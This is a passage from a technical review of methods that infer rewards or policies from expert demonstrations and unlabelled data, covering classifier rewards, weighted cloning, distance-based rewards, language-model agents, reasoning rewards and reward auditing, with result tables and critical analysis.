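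The penalty formula may explain this result. Suppose two recorded drivers both avoid collisions, one in the left lanes and one in the right. A reward for keeping left incurs a penalty because it gives the two drivers different returns. A reward that only punishes collisions gives them the same return, so it incurs none. The single demonstration made the left lanes falsely appear to matter, and the recordings correct this. But if the recorded drivers differ in how often they crash, the same penalty reduces the weight on collisions. In the unfavourable test, some of the unlabelled drivers followed a reward that did not penalise collisions.

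The similarity measure probably had little effect in this experiment. Audiffren and colleagues scale feature counts to lie between 0 and 1 and measure similarity as exp(−D/10), where D is the squared distance between two lists of counts. With four features, D is at most 4, so even the two most different trajectories would have a similarity of 0.67. If the experiment used this scaling, the penalty mostly discouraged weight on any feature that varied across the recordings, whether or not the trajectories were alike in other ways.

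### A classifier as the reward

ORIL, from Żołna and colleagues, assumes that a state is worth visiting if it is more typical of the demonstrations than of the unlabelled data. It works without a list of features or a model of the dynamics.

1. Train a classifier R(s) to output 1 for states from demonstrations and 0 for states from unlabelled trajectories.
2. Label every step in both datasets with the classifier's output, as though this were the reward.
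3. Run offline reinforcement learning on the labelled data. ORIL's version estimates action values and then clones a recorded action only if its estimated value is higher than that of the action the current policy would take.

Let d_E(s) be the share of demonstration states that are s, and d_U(s) the share of unlabelled states that are s. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, the training loss is smallest when

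R(s) = d_E(s) / (d_E(s) + d_U(s)).

A state with an expert frequency of 0.5 scores 0.83 if its unlabelled frequency is 0.1, but only 0.5 if its unlabelled frequency is 0.5. Adding recordings of good drivers to the unlabelled data therefore lowers the reward for driving well, even though the task and the expert haven't changed.

This dependence can reverse the learner's choice. Suppose the soft-optimal expert in the two-step environment goes left 62 per cent of the time. The start state always scores 0.5 because every trajectory begins there, so the learner's choice depends on the scores of G and L.

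| Share of unlabelled trajectories that go left | Score of G | Score of L | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.39 | goes left |
| 62% | 0.50 | 0.50 | indifferent |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.66 | goes right |

The learner goes left only if the expert goes left more often than the unlabelled trajectories do. In the last row, the unlabelled trajectories are better than the demonstrations under reward A, so the learner chooses the worse action every time. Żołna and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that successful episodes make up a smaller share of the unlabelled data than of the demonstrations.

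The classifier must also not be too accurate. A large enough network can memorise the few demonstrated states and give every other state a score of 0, including the good states in unlabelled episodes. To prevent this, Żołna and colleagues randomly distort the training images and train the classifier on only half of the unlabelled data. One variant also uses the first ten observations of each episode as a check, since nothing relevant to the task has happened by then. If the classifier scores the expert's early observations higher than those from unlabelled episodes, it must be relying on something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and training discourages that distinction.

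### How much of the unlabelled data is good?

ORIL's default version also corrects for good states in the unlabelled data, using a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Suppose that a share η of the unlabelled states comes from behaviour like the expert's and the rest from failures, so that

d_U = η d_E + (1 − η) d_F.

Ideally, the classifier would compare demonstrations with failures, but nobody has marked the failures. Rearranging the equation gives (1 − η) d_F = d_U − η d_E. The learner can therefore calculate any average over the failures by taking the average over the unlabelled data and subtracting η times the average over the demonstrations. The corrected loss is

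η · avg_E[−log R] + avg_U[−log(1 − R)] − η · avg_E[−log(1 − R)],

where avg_E and avg_U are averages over the demonstrations and the unlabelled data. This loss is smallest when R(s) = η d_E(s) / d_U(s), which is the probability that an unlabelled visit to s came from expert-like behaviour.

However large they are, the two datasets do not determine η, the fraction of unlabelled trajectories that are expert-like. Suppose the demonstrations in the two-step environment always go left and 40 per cent of the unlabelled trajectories do. Then η could be 0.4, if the other trajectories never go left, or 0.2, if a quarter of the others go left, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The corrected score of G is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

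The data give an upper limit for η, the expert-like share of the unlabelled data. If a state has an expert frequency of 0.5 and an unlabelled frequency of 0.1, η cannot exceed 0.2, because a larger share would produce more visits to that state than the data contain. If the learner assumes a larger η, the corrected loss has no minimum at that state, and the network can keep lowering it by pushing the score towards 1. The upper limit equals the true share only if some state that the expert visits never occurs in a failure, which the learner would have to assume.

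Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 for every task. They reported that about a quarter of the robot-arm episodes succeeded, but the number of demonstrations they drew from the successes implies a share between 32 and 60 per cent, depending on the task. The right value of η therefore probably differed between tasks.

With a perfect classifier, the correction would change the scores but not their order, because both formulas rise with d_E/d_U. It would not help the learner in the last row of the table above. In practice, it probably helps by making a real network less likely to score good unlabelled states as 0. The table below gives average returns over three runs for two of the four arm tasks. Each episode has 400 steps, and each step with the task solved earns 1.

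| Training method | Sliding a block | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning both datasets | 103 | 210 |
| Offline RL, reward 1 for demonstrations and 0 otherwise | 58 | 208 |
| ORIL without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| Offline RL with the true reward | 312 | 300 |

ORIL had higher returns than either form of cloning on all four arm tasks. Żołna and colleagues describe its returns as close to those obtained with the true reward, but on the sliding task they were only about two-thirds as high. On nine other simulated control tasks, ORIL was better than cloning on five, about equal on three and worse on one. When the experimenters doubled the data for a walking task by adding episodes from poor policies, pooled cloning lost 37 per cent of its return, while ORIL lost nothing. On a humanoid running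 task, however, the same change reduced ORIL's return by 27 per cent.

The third row of the table assigns a reward of 0 to every unlabelled step, as a classifier that memorised the demonstrations would. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that these zeros can do little harm when the rest of the data carry true rewards. If one visit in ten to every state-action pair has its true reward and the others have 0, the average reward is a tenth of the true reward everywhere, and the best policy is the same. More generally, false zeros add bias, but the extra data reduce sampling error. In the paper's bound, the bias grows in proportion to the length of the task and the sampling error grows with its square, so a large unlabelled set can be worth including in a long task. The result does not fully apply to ORIL's setting, where the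 1s on the demonstrations are invented as well.

### Weighted cloning

A learner can also use the classifier to decide which unlabelled actions to copy, without treating its output as a reward. Li and colleagues proposed such a method, WBCU, to avoid the damage that poor actions do to pooled cloning. It trains a classifier c(s, a) to separate demonstrated state-action pairs from the pooled data, and then clones the pooled data with each sample weighted by

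w(s, a) = c / (1 − c).

With unlimited data, this weight equals d_E/d_U, where d_U now refers to the pooled data. A pair with an expert frequency of 0.5 and a pooled frequency of 0.1 gets a weight of 5, while a pair with a frequency of 0.5 in both gets a weight of 1. Multiplying each weight by the pair's pooled frequency gives 0.5, the expert's frequency, in both cases. The effect of the unlabelled data therefore cancels, and the learner clones the expert, whereas a classifier reward still depends on the unlabelled data even in the limit.

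The cancellation also means that the unlabelled data can help only while demonstrations are scarce, and only if the classifier generalises. If the classifier stores a separate score for each pair, a pair that never occurs in the demonstrations gets a score of 0 and no weight, however good it is. Li and colleagues prove that WBCU then returns the same policy as cloning the demonstrations alone. WBCU can do better only if the classifier is smooth, so that pairs close to demonstrated ones also score highly. This applies MESSI's assumption about whole trajectories to single steps.

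Smoothness is not enough, because training labels the good unlabelled samples as negatives. Li and colleagues give a condition under which a linear classifier still ranks every good sample above every bad one. A boundary between the two groups must exist, and the trained classifier must be close to it relative to the gap between the groups. They say it is hard to know whether this condition holds in practice. No such boundary exists if a mediocre driver sometimes does exactly what the expert would do, since the same sample would then belong to both groups.

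Two earlier methods, both from 2022, use different weights. As Li and colleagues describe it, DemoDICE first looks for an occupancy d that minimises

KL(d, d_E) + α · KL(d, d_U),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and d must be possible under the dynamics. It then weights each sample by d/d_U. The second term keeps the learner close to where data are plentiful, but it also introduces a bias that more data would not remove. Suppose the expert goes left 62 per cent of the time and the pooled data 20 per cent. With α = 1, DemoDICE's target would go left 39 per cent of the time.

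DWBC trains the policy and the classifier together, and the classifier also takes as input the probability that the current policy gives to each recorded action. The classifier's loss has the same form as the positive-unlabelled correction, so it also requires an assumption about what share of the data is good. Li and colleagues object that, with the extra input, the classifier's output no longer corresponds to the ratio d_E/d_U.

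Li and colleagues compared the methods in the two robot experiments they used to test pooled cloning, with five runs each. The noisy-expert data contain ten more expert trajectories and five with random actions, and the replay data contain a million steps of an agent's training history. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The smoothness penalty pushes the length of the classifier's gradient towards 1 so that the classifier's output cannot change abruptly.

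| Method | Smoothness penalty | Noisy-expert data | Replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstration only | none | 38 | 38 |
| Pooled cloning | none | 35 | 92 |
| DWBC | default settings | 62 | 44 |
| DemoDICE | 0 | 31 | 66 |
| DemoDICE | 1 | 40 | 94 |
| DemoDICE | 10 | 49 | 94 |
| WBCU | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| WBCU | 1 | 64 | 94 |
| WBCU | 10 | 57 | 93 |

WBCU with a penalty of 1 has the highest or joint highest score on both datasets, but its margins over the best alternative are small. On the replay data, unweighted pooled cloning scored 92, so almost all of the benefit came from the extra data. On the noisy-expert data, WBCU was only two points ahead of DWBC, and its score of 64 is modest given that two-thirds of the unlabelled trajectories came from the expert.

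Averaging also obscures large differences between robots. With the noisy-expert data, pooled cloning did far better than cloning the demonstration alone on two robots and far worse on the other two. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the states visited in the clean and noisy trajectories overlapped.

Without the smoothness penalty, WBCU fell from 94 to 6 on the replay data, well below the 38 that the theory for separate scores would predict. This may be because the demonstration makes up only about one in a thousand of the pooled samples. The network trained on batches of 256, so most batches would have contained nothing from the demonstration, and a classifier that had memorised the demonstration would have given almost no weight to everything in those batches.

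### Rewards from distance to the demonstration

If a learner can measure the distance between states, it can reward each recorded state for being close to the expert's states, without using a classifier. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compares four rules of this kind.

- Min-Dist gives each state the negative distance to the nearest state in the demonstration.
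- Seg-Match divides the demonstration into as many segments as the recorded trajectory has steps, and compares step t only with segment t.
- Optimal transport pairs up the states of the two trajectories so that the total distance is as small as possible and every state is used equally.
- TemporalOT does the same but only pairs states that occur at about the same time.

Under Min-Dist and Seg-Match, a state's raw reward does not depend on how often other trajectories visit it, so good unlabelled data do not lower the reward for good behaviour. The reward does depend on the distance measure, which sets which states count as similar. Dong and colleagues mostly use cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. Doubling every joint angle and velocity of a robot therefore gives a state at distance zero from the original. Switching to Euclidean distance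 raised the average score of optimal transport on nine walking and running datasets from 74 to 78, but lowered TemporalOT's from 77 to 73.

The table gives average scores for two offline reinforcement-learning algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC, on these nine datasets with one demonstration each. The last column gives the average success rate on nine robot-arm tasks where the learner had two demonstrations and collected its own data.

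| Reward | IQL | ReBRAC, default settings | ReBRAC, tuned | Learner collects data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Dist | 75 | 83 | 84 | 0% |
| Seg-Match | 79 | 76 | 84 | 49% |
| Optimal transport | 74 | 81 | 84 | 44% |
| TemporalOT | 77 | 81 | 84 | 50% |
| True reward | 79 | 88 | 88 | 21% |

With recorded data and a well-tuned algorithm, the choice of rule made no visible difference. When the learner collected its own data, Min-Dist failed on every task, probably because it rewards closeness to any expert state, including the first ones in the demonstration. An arm that barely moves therefore gets almost the highest possible reward. Seg-Match removes this reward by requiring the arm to be where the expert was at the same stage. Recorded data may also prevent the problem, because offline algorithms keep the learner close to actions in the dataset.

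As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, scores fell for the two rules that ignore order, because a state could then resemble a moment in one demonstration but occur at the wrong point in the task. Scores did not fall for the rules that use timing. However, these rules assume that the learner works at about the expert's speed, so they would give a low reward to a slow but correct attempt.

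The learner received the true reward only for completing the task, which it rarely did by chance, so training on that reward produced the lowest success rate apart from Min-Dist in the last column. This shows that a reward can be useful for learning without defining the task. Training on the true reward is therefore not an upper limit for these comparisons, although authors often present it as one.

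### Demonstrations without actions

A learner cannot clone demonstrations that lack actions, such as videos, so it has to learn the link between actions and states from the unlabelled data. *Value from Observations* (Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2025) proposes VfO, a method for this setting that assumes the states experts visit are worth reaching.

1. Give every step in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every other step 0, or use a classifier like ORIL's.
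2. Learn a value v(s) for each state from both datasets, by making v(s) match the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This step does not use actions.
3. Clone the unlabelled actions, with each weighted by exp((r + γv(s′) − v(s))/λ), where s′ is the state that followed and λ is a temperature.

The method learns state values because it could not learn action values from these data. All the rewards of 1 are in the demonstrations, which don't record actions. The unlabelled data do record actions, but their rewards are all 0. A state's value connects the two datasets because it is the expected discounted number of future steps that would come from a demonstration if the learner followed a random mixture of both.

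Suppose the demonstrations in the two-step environment show "start, G" without actions, half of the unlabelled trajectories go left, and the learner mixes the datasets equally. Two-thirds of the visits to G then come from demonstrations, so v(G) is 0.67, while v(L) is 0 and the start state has a value of 1. Before dividing by λ, the exponent in the unlabelled data is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 for going left and 0 − 1 = −1 for going right. The learner would go left 66 per cent of the time with λ = 1, and almost always with λ = 0.1. If no unlabelled trajectory went left, the learner would have no example of that action to copy, even if the demonstrations clearly showed that G was the goal.

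When the dynamics are random, the weights can also favour risky actions, because each weight depends on the state that happened to follow. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state worth 0.6, and a risky one leads to a state worth 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.1, the risky action gets about 27 times as much weight on average, although its expected value is lower.

Bloesch and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because they mostly mixed expert trajectories with very poor ones, which a classifier could easily separate. In their own benchmark, the unlabelled data come from cloned policies with a range of skill levels. They train each policy on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations and record 1,000 episodes from it. The resulting data resemble what a robot would collect while improving through practice, and contain no obvious group of expert episodes. The researchers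 report that VfO was competitive with existing methods for demonstrations without actions, and that first experiments with repeated self-improvement were positive. Their criticism of earlier tests also applies to the noisy-expert data that Li and colleagues used, which contain only purely random actions and perfect ones.

### Choosing settings when the reward is hidden

All these methods have settings that affect the result, such as λ in MESSI, η in ORIL and the smoothness penalty in WBCU. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer would try several values and keep the one with the highest return. Someone without the reward could not do this, because they could not calculate the return. Benchmarks hide the reward from the learner but not from the experimenter, so published scores may depend on tuning that a user could not do.

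The clearest case is the tuned column for ReBRAC in the table above. For each dataset and rule, Dong and colleagues tried 25 combinations of two settings and reported the best result. This raised Seg-Match's average score from 76 to 84, and its score on one dataset from 2 to 44. The four rules differ by less than one point with tuned settings but by up to eight with the default settings. The finding that the choice of rule hardly matters therefore holds for someone who can measure the true return, while Min-Dist looks like the safer choice with this algorithm for someone who can't. Even the default settings depend indirectly on the true reward, because ReBRAC's developers used the true rewards of the same datasets to choose them.

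Researchers also use the true reward to choose demonstrations. Dong and colleagues use the trajectory with the highest true return in each dataset, and Żołna and colleagues draw theirs from successful or high-scoring episodes. This is a reasonable substitute for an expert if a real user has someone who can recognise good work. Żołna and colleagues were stricter about settings. They kept η fixed, took the other settings from earlier work, and averaged returns over the second half of training instead of picking the best point. However, they chose the positive-unlabelled version as ORIL's default because it had the best overall results.

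Deciding when to stop training raises the same problem. Audiffren and colleagues compared MESSI with a simpler method that repeatedly reweights the unlabelled trajectories by their probability under the current reward. The simpler method briefly did better than MESSI and then got worse, and a user could not have noticed the peak. They argue that MESSI is safe to stop at any time because its performance keeps improving, but they could see this improvement only by measuring performance with the true reward.

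The quantities a user can measure are poor substitutes. The classifier's training loss is misleading because, in ORIL, it is lowest when the classifier scores every unlabelled state as 0, and that reward led to some of the lowest returns in the experiment. Checking how well the policy predicts held-out demonstrations is more useful, but it tests only the states the expert visits and leaves fewer demonstrations for training. A user could also run the candidate policies and have a person judge the results, which is practical for a handful of candidates but hardly for 25 combinations on every task.

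## What happens with language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads its situation and writes its next action as text, such as a search query or a click on a named button. Developers usually train these agents by behaviour cloning, also called supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories. Reinforcement learning is often impractical because many environments give no signal of whether a task succeeded. A website may accept a booking form without showing whether every field was right. Unlabelled interaction data are still easy to collect, because the agent can press a different button and see what happens.

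In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect such data by having the agent propose alternatives to the expert's action at every state in the demonstrations, carry out each one and record the text of the state that follows. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent tried eight alternatives at each of 21,031 demonstrated steps, which gave 189,279 transitions, counting the expert's own. The data show the state immediately after each action the expert didn't take, but not what would happen after that.

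The agent can learn from these transitions in two ways.

- Implicit world modelling trains the agent's network to predict the text of the next state from the current state and action, and then clones the expert with the same network. The agent never plans with its predictions, so any benefit comes from what the network has absorbed about the environment.
- Self-reflection shows the model the expert's action, a few alternatives and all the outcomes, and asks it to explain why the expert's action was best. The agent then learns to write this explanation followed by the expert's action, given only the current state.

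### Results in eight environments

The table gives success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For SearchQA, the figure is an F1 score, which measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Environment | Task | Prompting only | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | household chores | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
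| ScienceWorld | laboratory experiments | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | multi-day itineraries | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | tasks that need several function calls | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | retail customer service | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | questions that need several searches | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | online shopping | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
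| WebArena-Lite | tasks on realistic websites | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat cloning in every environment with two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck, although some of the gains are tiny. The BFCLv3 scores are all multiples of 1/75, which suggests a test set of 75 tasks, so the four-point gain in the table would mean three more tasks solved.

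Extra training may explain part of the gain from world modelling. Zhang and colleagues state that world modelling used no more updates than cloning. On ALFWorld, however, one pass over the transitions in batches of 16 takes about 11,800 updates, compared with about 2,600 for two passes over the demonstrations. The limit on updates therefore seems to apply only to the cloning stage.

The extra data can replace some of the demonstrations. On WebShop, either method trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than cloning trained on all of them. On ALFWorld, half were enough.

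The advantage also held on tasks unlike those in training. In unfamiliar ALFWorld settings, the cloned 8B agent's success rate was 63.3 per cent, compared with 78.1 after world modelling and 72.7 after self-reflection. Gains on the harder variants of BFCLv3 were much smaller, from 6.7 per cent to 7.6 after world modelling and 8.0 after self-reflection. On the variants that leave out a function the agent needs, to test whether it notices, self-reflection completed one or two fewer tasks than cloning for two of the three models.

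Some of these environments do have a reward, which the researchers withheld during the first stage of training. They then continued training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. The next table gives the 8B model's success rates before and after GRPO.

| Starting point | WebShop before | WebShop after | ALFWorld before | ALFWorld after |
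|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.0 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 83.6 |
| Cloning | 47.3 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 93.8 |
| World modelling | 58.6 | 91.4 | 85.9 | 97.7 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 98.5 |

After cloning, training with the true reward added 33 points on WebShop and 13 on ALFWorld. World modelling without any reward added 11 and 5 points, about a third as much. The two gains largely add up, since the agents that started ahead also finished ahead. Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing on WebShop with this model, probably because an agent that rarely succeeds gets few rewards to learn from.

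### What takes the place of the reward

Self-reflection assumes that the expert's action is at least as good as each alternative. The same inequality defines the feasible reward set, so this assumption alone does not narrow that set. The choice among the remaining rewards comes from the reason given in the model's explanation.

Several baselines help separate the effect of this assumption from the effect of the observed outcomes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, without showing it any outcomes. A method based on STaR, an earlier technique, has the model explain the expert's actions without seeing the alternatives or their outcomes.

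| Training | Compares actions | Uses outcomes of alternatives | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | no | no | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| STaR-style explanations | no | no | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| DPO | yes | no | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| World modelling | no | yes | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | yes | yes | 58.2 | 85.2 |

On these two tasks, learning the outcomes of actions mattered more than comparing actions. World modelling never compares the expert's action with another, yet it did as well as self-reflection. DPO gained about half as much, and even that overstates how well it worked, because training collapsed within tens of steps and the table reports the best point before the collapse. Explanations without outcomes lowered performance, possibly because the model made up facts about the environment. Explanations seem to help more when a plan has to satisfy many constraints, as in TravelPlanner,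 where self-reflection scored 7 points higher than world modelling with the 8B model.

The outcomes can be informative about reward because they are in English. A pretrained model already associates a description such as "payment declined" with failure, so it can judge an action that leads there even though the transition contains no reward label. In the two-step environment, where states are arbitrary symbols, learning that "right" leads to L reveals nothing about the reward at L. In ALFWorld, many alternative actions produced the message "Nothing happens", and in Tau-Bench some produced "Unknown action". Associating such messages with failure could mislead an agent whose job was to test software by provoking errors.

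One of the published WebShop examples shows how an explanation can go beyond the evidence. The customer wants blue wireless headphones for under $130, and the product page offers "non-ears blue" and "blue with ears". The expert chose the version without ears. The model's explanation for this choice is that ears "may not be the desired style", although the request doesn't mention them. The two options may have been equally good, in which case the preference in the explanation is made up.

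Such ties become more likely as the number of alternatives grows. Zhang and colleagues found that world modelling kept improving with more alternatives per state, while self-reflection worked best with two to four. They explain that larger sets sometimes include other actions that would have led to success. The model can still learn from those actions through world modelling, but in self-reflection it has to argue against them.

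The experiments also used the true reward in less obvious ways. For Tau-Bench, the researchers had a language model attempt each training task four times and kept only trajectories with a final reward of 1. For SearchQA, they kept trajectories whose answers matched the answer key, which left 2,082 trajectories from 7,000 questions. The unlabelled data may also contain traces of the reward. In one WebShop example, the description of the page displayed after a purchase mentions a reward score but omits the number.

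### A reward for reasoning

Early experience never produces an explicit reward. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer one from worked solutions to mathematical, medical and scientific questions. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). These dynamics are known exactly, so the learner contrasts its own attempts with the expert's, much as ORIL does with unlabelled robot data.

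Their method, R-AIRL, repeats three steps.

1. The model writes several solutions to each question.
2. A classifier learns to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good set contains the expert's solutions and any of the model's own that reach the expert's answer. The bad set contains the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's with deliberate mistakes added.
3. The model trains with GRPO on the reward log D − log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimated probability that the solution is good.

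Step 2 uses more than the expert's behaviour. If a question has one right answer and the expert found it, checking whether the model reaches the same answer is equivalent to marking its work with an answer key. In an ablation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 31 per cent of problems without this check and 56 per cent with it. The check also raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and adding deliberate mistakes raised it to 0.54.

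The classifier can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last token. Scoring only the last token was usually best. The table compares that version with cloning and with a reward for correct answers, showing the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Dataset | Model | Cloning | R-AIRL, last token | True outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
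| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward came close to the true one on school mathematics, but elsewhere it did only slightly better than cloning, or worse. Scoring every token could fail badly. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved only 38.4 per cent of GSM8K problems, far fewer than after cloning. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

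Fanconi and colleagues also used the reward to choose the best of 16 attempted solutions. This beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method, by up to 17.4 points. The reward therefore contains information about which solutions are correct.

A reward can rank whole solutions well and still be wrong for individual tokens. Potential shaping can move reward from a late token to an early one without changing which solution to a question has the highest total, so behaviour alone cannot determine where in a solution the reward belongs. The researchers tested the token rewards by inserting an arithmetic mistake into a correct solution and looking for the sharpest drop in reward. With every token scored, the drop was within one token of the mistake up to 65.8 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent by chance. However, the inserted mistakes were changed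 numbers and operators, the same kinds that the classifier had learned to recognise in step 2. The result shows that the classifier can find such mistakes, which is useful, but not that the demonstrations revealed how much the expert valued each step.

### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the reward as a short Python program. The model proposes several programs based on some expert trajectories. A search procedure scores each program by how well it assigns high values to expert states and low values to states from other trajectories. It then keeps the best programs and returns them to the model with examples they scored incorrectly. A person can read and check the resulting reward, unlike a neural network.

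In BabyAI, a grid world with balls, keys and coloured doors, the other trajectories came from an agent acting at random. With eight expert trajectories per task, the search found reward programs that scored every expert state higher than every random one in all 20 tasks. Sapora and colleagues then trained new agents on these rewards. The table compares their success rates with those of agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, an earlier method that uses a neural network as the classifier and was given 2,000 expert trajectories per task.

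| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Perfect separation did not guarantee a good reward. On the matching-door task, the agent trained on the program succeeded less than half as often as the one trained on the true reward. The program may have rewarded the wrong outcome, or rewarded the right one in a way that made learning difficult, and the separation score cannot be used to determine which. An agent acting at random seldom does something nearly right, such as opening a door of the wrong colour, so a program that checked only whether a door was open could still get a perfect score. In the last row, the equal success rates are weak evidence for the program, because neither agent learned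 the task.

The experimenters also supplied some knowledge of the goal. BabyAI episodes end when the agent succeeds, so the experimenters used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example. The language model therefore received examples of success, which is more information than an ordinary demonstration provides. For tasks in an Android clock app, the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator. A program that only checked which app was open could separate the positive examples from these negative ones, unless the language model had also used its option to mark unfinished clock screens as negative.

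For simulated walking robots, Sapora and colleagues ran ten rounds, each time adding the newly trained agent's trajectories to the negative examples. This can expose a program that rewards the wrong thing, because the agent will find and exploit the flaw. But once the agent has learned to walk well, its good trajectories also become negative examples, as with ORIL. The agents achieved between 77 and 97 per cent of the returns from training on the true reward.

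GRACE probably needs few demonstrations because the language model has prior knowledge. Among the programs that fit eight trajectories, the model tends to write one that a programmer would find natural. This is a sensible way to choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well when the task is familiar, but the demonstrations do not justify the choice.

### Measuring the ambiguity

R-AIRL and GRACE each return a single reward, with no indication of how many others would have fitted the data. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a probability distribution over rewards and treats its spread as a measure of ambiguity. It applies this method to language models whose training reward is known. The expert is a model trained with reinforcement learning to avoid text that an automatic classifier judges toxic, and the baseline is the same model before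 that training. Both models continue the same prompts by about 20 tokens.

The auditor assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text o. For a pair of continuations a and b, it models the probability that a is the better one as

1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(a) − R(b)))),

and counts the expert's continuation as the winner. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution over the weights θ and updates it on the pairs.

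This formula suits the experts' training, which maximised the reward minus β times the divergence from the baseline. At the optimum, the expert's probability for a continuation o is the baseline's multiplied by exp(R(o)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one of two continuations, a and b, came from the expert and the other from the baseline, the odds that a is the expert's are exp((R(a) − R(b))/β), which is the auditor's formula with α = 1/β. With unlimited pairs, the comparisons would identify the differences in reward between continuations of the same prompt, up to scale. This result requires fully optimised experts, unrestricted sampling from both models and a reward that is linear in the features. The experiments met these conditions only approximately at best.

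Bou and colleagues measure the spread by the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it fell from −196 after one round of updating to −897 after five. The reward's accuracy in picking out the expert's continuation barely changed, from 0.760 to 0.752. Bou and colleagues interpret the fall in spread as a large reduction in ambiguity.

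The fall looks large because it is summed over all the weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal state, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16 per cent. Exact updating would give the same distribution whether the same data arrived in one round or five, so the difference must come from additional data or from the approximations used.

A narrower distribution also isn't evidence that the assumed form of reward is correct. The spread measures ambiguity among linear rewards on the chosen features, and it would shrink even if the true reward were not one of them. Each pair adds α²p(1 − p)(φ(a) − φ(b))² to the certainty about a weight, where φ here is that weight's feature and p is the predicted probability that a wins. This amount is never negative and is largest when p is one half. Pairs with randomly assigned winners would keep p near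 one half, so they would narrow the distribution at least as fast as informative pairs.

Comparing the inferred reward with the known reward is a better check. The inferred reward ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one about 83 per cent of the time for the 1B model and about 92 per cent for an 8B model. When Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline on the inferred reward from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as with the known reward. Retraining on the reward from round one instead led to fragments such as "Edit. And". The known reward measures only toxicity, so calling these fragments a failure relies on a broader standard.

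The audit recovered a reward that works much like the original on the kind of prompt tested, but it did not establish that the two rewards are the same. A reward that mainly penalised swear words could agree with the toxicity classifier on most of these continuations and still miss a politely worded insult. On a second task, helpfulness, the inferred reward picked out the expert's answer about 73 per cent of the time, which leaves even more room for rewards that differ from the true one.

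## What if the expert errs or sees more than the learner?

Most of the results so far assume that the learner's model of the expert's behaviour is correct. Human experts can break that assumption by making systematic mistakes or by acting on information that the recordings don't contain.

### Telling a preference from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could infer the behavioural model together with the reward. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows this policy and the environment perfectly, so neither more demonstrations nor more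 unlabelled data could help.

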